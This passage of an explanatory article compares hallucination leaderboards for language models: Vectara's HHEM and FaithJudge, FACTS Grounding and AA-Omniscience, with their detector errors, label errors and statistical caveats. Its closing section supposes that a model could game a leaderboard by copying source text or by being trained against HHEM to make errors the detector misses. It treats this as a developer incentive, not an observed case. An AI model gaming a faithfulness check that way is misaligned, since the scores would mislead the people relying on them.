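| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

(The FaithBench figures differ slightly from those above partly because Tamber and colleagues left out benign and questionable summaries.)

HHEM-1.0, which produced the leaderboard's first edition, did well on old models' summaries but little better than guessing on those in RAGTruth. HHEM-2.1-Open did better on newer summaries but scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though it was trained on part of that corpus. Though tiny, it outperformed several larger detectors. Still, these results fall short of the high correlation that Vectara's argument requires.

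The results don't apply directly to HHEM-2.3, the commercial detector used for the current leaderboard. It also checks much longer articles, which may be harder to judge. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the trained detector's F1 was 70% for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 50% for longer ones. The LLM judge's F1 fell from 72% to 62%. Those tests used questions instead of summaries and did not include HHEM.

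### FaithJudge: showing the judge some examples

Tamber and colleagues proposed a more accurate method called FaithJudge. It gives an LLM judge other models' summaries of the same article, with the human annotators' marks and labels, before the judge assesses a summary. On FaithBench, the judge received nine labelled summaries and assessed the tenth.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

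½ × (322/396 + 176/203) = 84%

The same model got 68.8% at best without the examples. FaithJudge was much less reliable on benign summaries, flagging 34 of 84.

Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten models by counting inversions, which are pairs of models that appear in opposite orders in two rankings. Compared with the human annotators' ranking, FaithJudge's had 6 inversions and the HHEM leaderboard's had 16. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the leaderboard matched the annotators' order on 29 pairs, while a random ranking would match on about half.

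This comparison favours FaithJudge, which judged the same 750 summaries as the annotators, while the leaderboard covered about 1,000 articles. The count of 16 inversions also depends on which rankings are compared. The leaderboard ranking of the same ten models in the FaithBench paper has only five inversions against that paper's human ranking. Tamber and colleagues used the worst label that a majority of annotators supported, instead of the worst from any annotator, and the leaderboard may have changed between the two papers.

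FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs labelled summaries of every article it uses. Its leaderboard covers the 75 FaithBench articles and up to 150 sources for each RAGTruth task. To use it on Vectara's 7,731 new articles, people would first have to label several summaries of each one.

### Do detectors rely on surface cues?

A detector could agree with people fairly often just by measuring how many words a summary shares with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier on such surface features. They then sorted summaries by difficulty, counting a summary as hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six detectors they tested did worse on the hard summaries, with especially sharp drops for SummaC and the question-answering metric QuestEval.

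They also tested the detectors on unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with small edits. A good detector's score should rise after the correction and stay the same after a harmless paraphrase, but some detectors' scores changed more after the paraphrase. Adding a random sentence from the source often raised an unfaithful summary's score as much as fixing the error did. This can happen with SummaC because it averages sentence scores. In the earlier bridge example, adding a third sentence that scores 0.96 would raise the average from 0.51 to 0.66 without correcting the wrong date.

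GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, was the most robust of the six, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source article. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true summary above a false one, even though the altered article supported only the false one. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time.

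The six detectors did not include HHEM, which might depend less on word overlap because its original training data contained near-identical sentence pairs. Faulty labels may also explain part of the drop on hard summaries, since a classifier's correct judgment could easily look like a confident mistake if people had mislabelled the summary.

### Errors in the human labels

RAGTruth's annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but two people can miss the same error. When a later project, RAGTruth++, re-annotated 408 of the responses, the number of passages marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865, according to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

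Yu and colleagues then rechecked 2,675 responses from the RAGTruth test set. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of them, and two of the researchers reviewed each of those. They counted 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original labels had. Many of the missed errors were small. For example, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but one response listed "100 passengers and 5 crew".

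They also tested Vectara's commercial HHEM against the new labels. Among the 408 responses, every one that HHEM flagged contained a hallucination, but it caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated responses. On the larger set, which includes the error-prone Yelp overviews, it caught 60.8%, and 89.4% of its flags were correct.

More flags don't necessarily mean better labels, though. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that three LLM judges flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of 176 RAGTruth answers that annotators had marked clean. The annotators may have missed errors, or the judges may have been too strict, and the data don't show which.

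In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of news summaries, SummEval and the CNN/DailyMail half of QAGS. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the three disagreed. When both models disagreed with the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on the QAGS data rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

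These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, and when they couldn't agree, the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. They also reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed SummEval cases, and none where both models agreed with the original label, so any error shared by all three went uncorrected.

Chen and colleagues measured how reliably individual annotators check answers against long sources. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time, so the final labels combined several votes. Chen and colleagues also showed that using a model's verdicts as the answer key can overstate a judge's accuracy. One LLM judge was 93% accurate against labels from an LLM, but only 74% accurate against the human-verified labels.

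### How detector errors distort a rate

A detector's mistakes affect a published hallucination rate in two ways. Missed hallucinations lower it, and false alarms raise it:

reported rate = true rate × share of bad summaries caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good summaries wrongly flagged

In this invented example, a detector catches 70% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Two models each write 1,000 summaries.

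| True rate | Bad summaries caught | Good summaries flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.3% |
| 15% | 105 of 150 | 42.5 of 850 | 14.75% |

The worse model's true rate is 7.5 times the better one's, but its reported rate is only 2.3 times as high. The better model's reported rate is more than three times its true rate, and most of its flagged summaries are faithful. The worse model's reported rate is close to its true rate only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

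HHEM probably made a different mix of errors on the original leaderboard. The best model had a reported rate of 0.6%, so HHEM can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of that model's good summaries. Missed hallucinations may have been the larger problem, as they were in RAGTruth++. A detector that caught 27% of bad summaries and never flagged a good one would report true hallucination rates of 2% and 15% as 0.5% and 4.1%. The ranking would be correct, but both models would look far more faithful than they are.

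All of this assumes the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates for every model. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia tested five detectors on 11 datasets and found a bias against text that paraphrases its source heavily. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 2%, and the detector catches 70% of the bad summaries from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries from the model that paraphrases and 1% from the one that copies, their reported rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%.

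## Can hallucination rates be compared?

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on Vectara's leaderboard in August 2025 and 15.1% on the board that replaced it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 81% for the same model on questions it had to answer from memory. All three figures can be correct because each is a different count of errors divided by a different total.

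### Vectara's old board and its new one

The table pairs rates from the August 2025 README with rates from the new board. Some of the new board's rates come from Vectara's relaunch announcement and from CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a snapshot by a company that sells access to the models.

| Model | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting | 1.4% | 15.1% |
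| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Grok-3 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 11.3% |

Rates in one column can't be converted to rates in the other by multiplying by a fixed number. GPT-5's rate rose more than tenfold, while Flash-Lite's hardly changed. GPT-5 had been the best of these seven models but fell behind DeepSeek-R1, which had been the worst by a wide margin.

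R1's rate fell, even though Vectara designed the new board to be harder. One possible reason is that R1 tends to pad short texts with background details, which longer articles make less necessary and the new prompt forbids. The new board may instead have tested R1's May 2025 update, which had a rate of 7.7% on the old board. In that case, the update's rate rose too.

Vectara attributes the generally higher rates to the new articles, but it also changed the prompt at the same time and, almost certainly, the detector. The previous detector change doubled Claude 2's rate, apparently with no new summaries. Vectara could measure how much the new detector affected the rates by running it on the old summaries. Until someone does that, readers can't tell from a model's old and new rates whether it became more or less faithful.

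### Refusals

Comparing two models on the same leaderboard avoids most of these problems, but the models may not have summarised the same articles. In 2023, Vectara calculated rates only on articles that every model had summarised, so that no model could gain by skipping the hard ones. On the new leaderboard, Vectara scores each model on the articles it summarised, even if other models skipped them.

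The switch probably came before the relaunch, although the August 2025 README still described the old rule and listed 831 shared articles. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gave some of that month's rates to more decimal places, including 0.795% for o3-mini at its high setting and 1.49% for GPT-4o. These rates match 8 and 15 flagged summaries out of 1,006, but no whole number of summaries out of 831 gives 0.795%.

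The effect can be large. One entry on the March 2026 board had a hallucination rate of 4.3% and an answer rate of only 62.7%. If Vectara gave the model all 7,731 articles, the counts were roughly these:

- The model summarised 4,847 articles, and HHEM flagged 208 of the summaries.
- It did not summarise the other 2,884.

If the model had summarised every article, its hallucination rate could have been anywhere from 2.7% (no further errors) to 40% (an error in every skipped article). If HHEM had flagged 20% of the missing summaries, the overall rate would have been about 10%. The model produced an unflagged summary for only 60% of the articles, while a model that summarised every article with a 15% hallucination rate would have done so for 85%.

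Vectara publishes the answer rate because of this problem, and it left models with answer rates below 95% out of the charts in its announcement. That cutoff limits the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A model with a 3.3% hallucination rate that skipped 5% of the articles could have had a rate of up to 8.1% if it had summarized them all.

In 2023, most refusals came from content filters that reacted to words in ordinary news stories, so a low answer rate doesn't mean that a model is avoiding hard articles. Vectara noticed that some of the models that refused most also hallucinated most. Palm-Chat had the highest hallucination rate and the lowest answer rate, at 88.8%. The new prompt adds another cause of refusals, because it includes a fixed refusal sentence that a more cautious model may use more often.

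### Length

Since a single error is enough to fail a summary, a longer one has more chances to fail. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, then for a summary of *n* sentences

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing a hallucination, a four-sentence summary will contain at least one 7.8% of the time and an eight-sentence summary 14.9% of the time. Two models with the same error rate per sentence could therefore have very different hallucination rates if their summaries differ in length. The effect of length may be even larger, because RAGTruth found that errors in news summaries were more common near the end.

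Summary length may also partly explain why hallucination rates rise with article length on the new board. Longer articles are harder to read, but they also allow longer summaries, because the prompt caps each summary at 20% of the article's length.

Still, differences between models often outweigh the effect of length. A later leader of the new board averaged 172 words per summary, about twice the typical length on the old board. In August 2025, the updated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 139 words and had a hallucination rate of 7.7%, while the original averaged 77 words and had a rate of 14.3%. Google's small Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%.

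The same formula helps with studies that count sentences instead of summaries. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked in medical notes written by language models. This rate can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 1.4% on Vectara's old leaderboard, which is a share of summaries. At 1.47% per sentence, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination. The true share would be lower if hallucinations cluster in the same notes, but still far above 1.47%.

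### Sampling error

A different set of articles would have produced slightly different rates. For a rate *p* measured on *n* summaries, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A rate of 1.5% on 1,000 texts has a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 0.75% to 2.25%. Most of the top 25 models on the August 2025 leaderboard fall within that range. Comparing two models is often somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest, because both summarised the same articles and an unusually hard selection would hurt both. Even so, a gap of two or three summaries in 1,000 is weak evidence that one model is more faithful.

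The new board uses 7,731 articles, which narrows the margin of error to about 0.3 points for a rate of 1.5% and 0.7 points for a rate of 10%. Close rankings are still uncertain. In CodingFleet's May 2026 snapshot, five models from five companies had rates between 10.1% and 10.8%, and their order could easily change with another set of articles.

The same model can also get different rates depending on which company hosts it, since hosts may compress or configure it differently. CodingFleet lists Llama 3.3 70B at 4.1% through one host and 4.9% through another. If both figures come from the full set of articles, the gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce. CodingFleet lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 5.8% and 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

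None of these margins accounts for the detector's mistakes. Testing more articles reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for a detector that misses the same kind of hallucination every time.

### Other tests of faithfulness

Vectara has a second leaderboard, which uses FaithJudge, the LLM judge that is given labelled examples. Its results differ sharply from those on the main leaderboard, even for the same models in the same year. The FaithJudge rates below come from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

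| Model | HHEM board, August 2025 | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

Of the five models, the one that ranks worst on the HHEM board ranks best on FaithJudge. Part of the difference comes from FaithJudge's harder texts, and part comes from its judge, which detects errors better than HHEM does.

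Google's FACTS Grounding covers a wider range of tasks. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that people wrote for it. Some requests ask for a summary. Others ask a question about the document or want it rewritten. Scoring has two parts:

1. LLM judges check whether the response deals with the request. A response that doesn't is disqualified and counts as inaccurate.
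2. Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original version) each decide whether the document supports every claim. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

The first step is meant to stop models from scoring well by giving almost no information. In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The report supports this, but the user learns very little. Disqualification lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

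Subtracting a FACTS score from 100% therefore doesn't give a hallucination rate in Vectara's sense, because the remainder includes evasive answers. Vectara leaves unanswered articles out of its rate. If it counted them as failures, the model with the 62.7% answer rate would have a failure rate of 40% instead of 4.3%.

The FACTS judges make mistakes too. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on about 400 responses that people had labelled. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4o passed 32% of the unsupported responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. Their balanced accuracy works out at 69% to 75%. The judges also scored their own models' responses 3.23% higher on average, so the benchmark uses judges from three companies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but new judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable either.

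Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, used a single judge, GPT-4o, for its hallucination index. According to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, Galileo gave models documents of up to 100,000 tokens and asked them to find particular information. GPT-4o judged each response several times, reasoning step by step, and scored it 1 if the document supported it and 0 if not. Repeating the judgment reduces random variation in the verdicts, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for OpenAI's own models.

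### AA-Omniscience: a test of memory

AA-Omniscience also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it doesn't measure faithfulness at all. Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, medicine and software, without giving them any documents or tools. It tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and

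hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26% because it declined most of the rest.

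This formula has an odd consequence. Suppose a model learns the answers to 30 questions it used to decline:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 20% |
| After | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% |

The model answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors, yet its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 50%. Jackson and colleagues rank models by a different score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which rises from 40 to 70 in this example.

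A model can do well on this test and poorly on Vectara's, or the reverse. The first three rows below come from CodingFleet's snapshot. The AA-Omniscience figure for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

| Model | Vectara, new board | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 4% |

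These four models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Declining to guess at an obscure fact is a different skill from keeping to a document. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience, yet HHEM finds unsupported material in about one in eight of its summaries. Four models are too few to show that the two skills conflict, and the two tests may have used different reasoning settings.

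AA-Omniscience has also changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model in August, and version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' overall scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is therefore not strictly comparable with the older figures in the table.

### Copying, tuning and commercial interests

Companies advertise low hallucination rates, so they have a reason to aim for them. The easiest way to get a low rate would be to copy sentences from the article, as the newsletter *ThePrompt* pointed out in a critique of the original leaderboard. Vectara accepts that copying would score well and treats summary quality as a separate question. The new 20% limit stops a model from returning the whole article, but the model could still return the first fifth.

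A developer could also use HHEM to train a model, by generating several summaries of each article and rewarding the one that the detector scores highest. This might make the model more faithful, but it might also teach it to make the kinds of errors that HHEM misses. Such training is cheap because HHEM has a free version, and the original articles were public too.

Keeping the new articles private doesn't stop developers from training their models against the detector, since HHEM-2.3 is sold commercially and the free version is a rough substitute. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this to improve its leaderboard ranking.

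Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, so a model tuned to the public questions should score higher on those. Across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. FACTS Grounding allows the same comparison, with 860 public prompts and 859 private ones. Vectara's new board doesn't, because all its articles are private.

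Vectara's commercial interest shows in its relaunch announcement, which reported higher hallucination rates for leading models and ended by offering readers HHEM and the hallucination corrector. Vectara said it made the test harder because the top models' scores had bunched together, which the August 2025 rates confirm. Outsiders could check the 0.9% rate for Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, against the old articles, but they can't check any model's rate on the new leaderboard this way.
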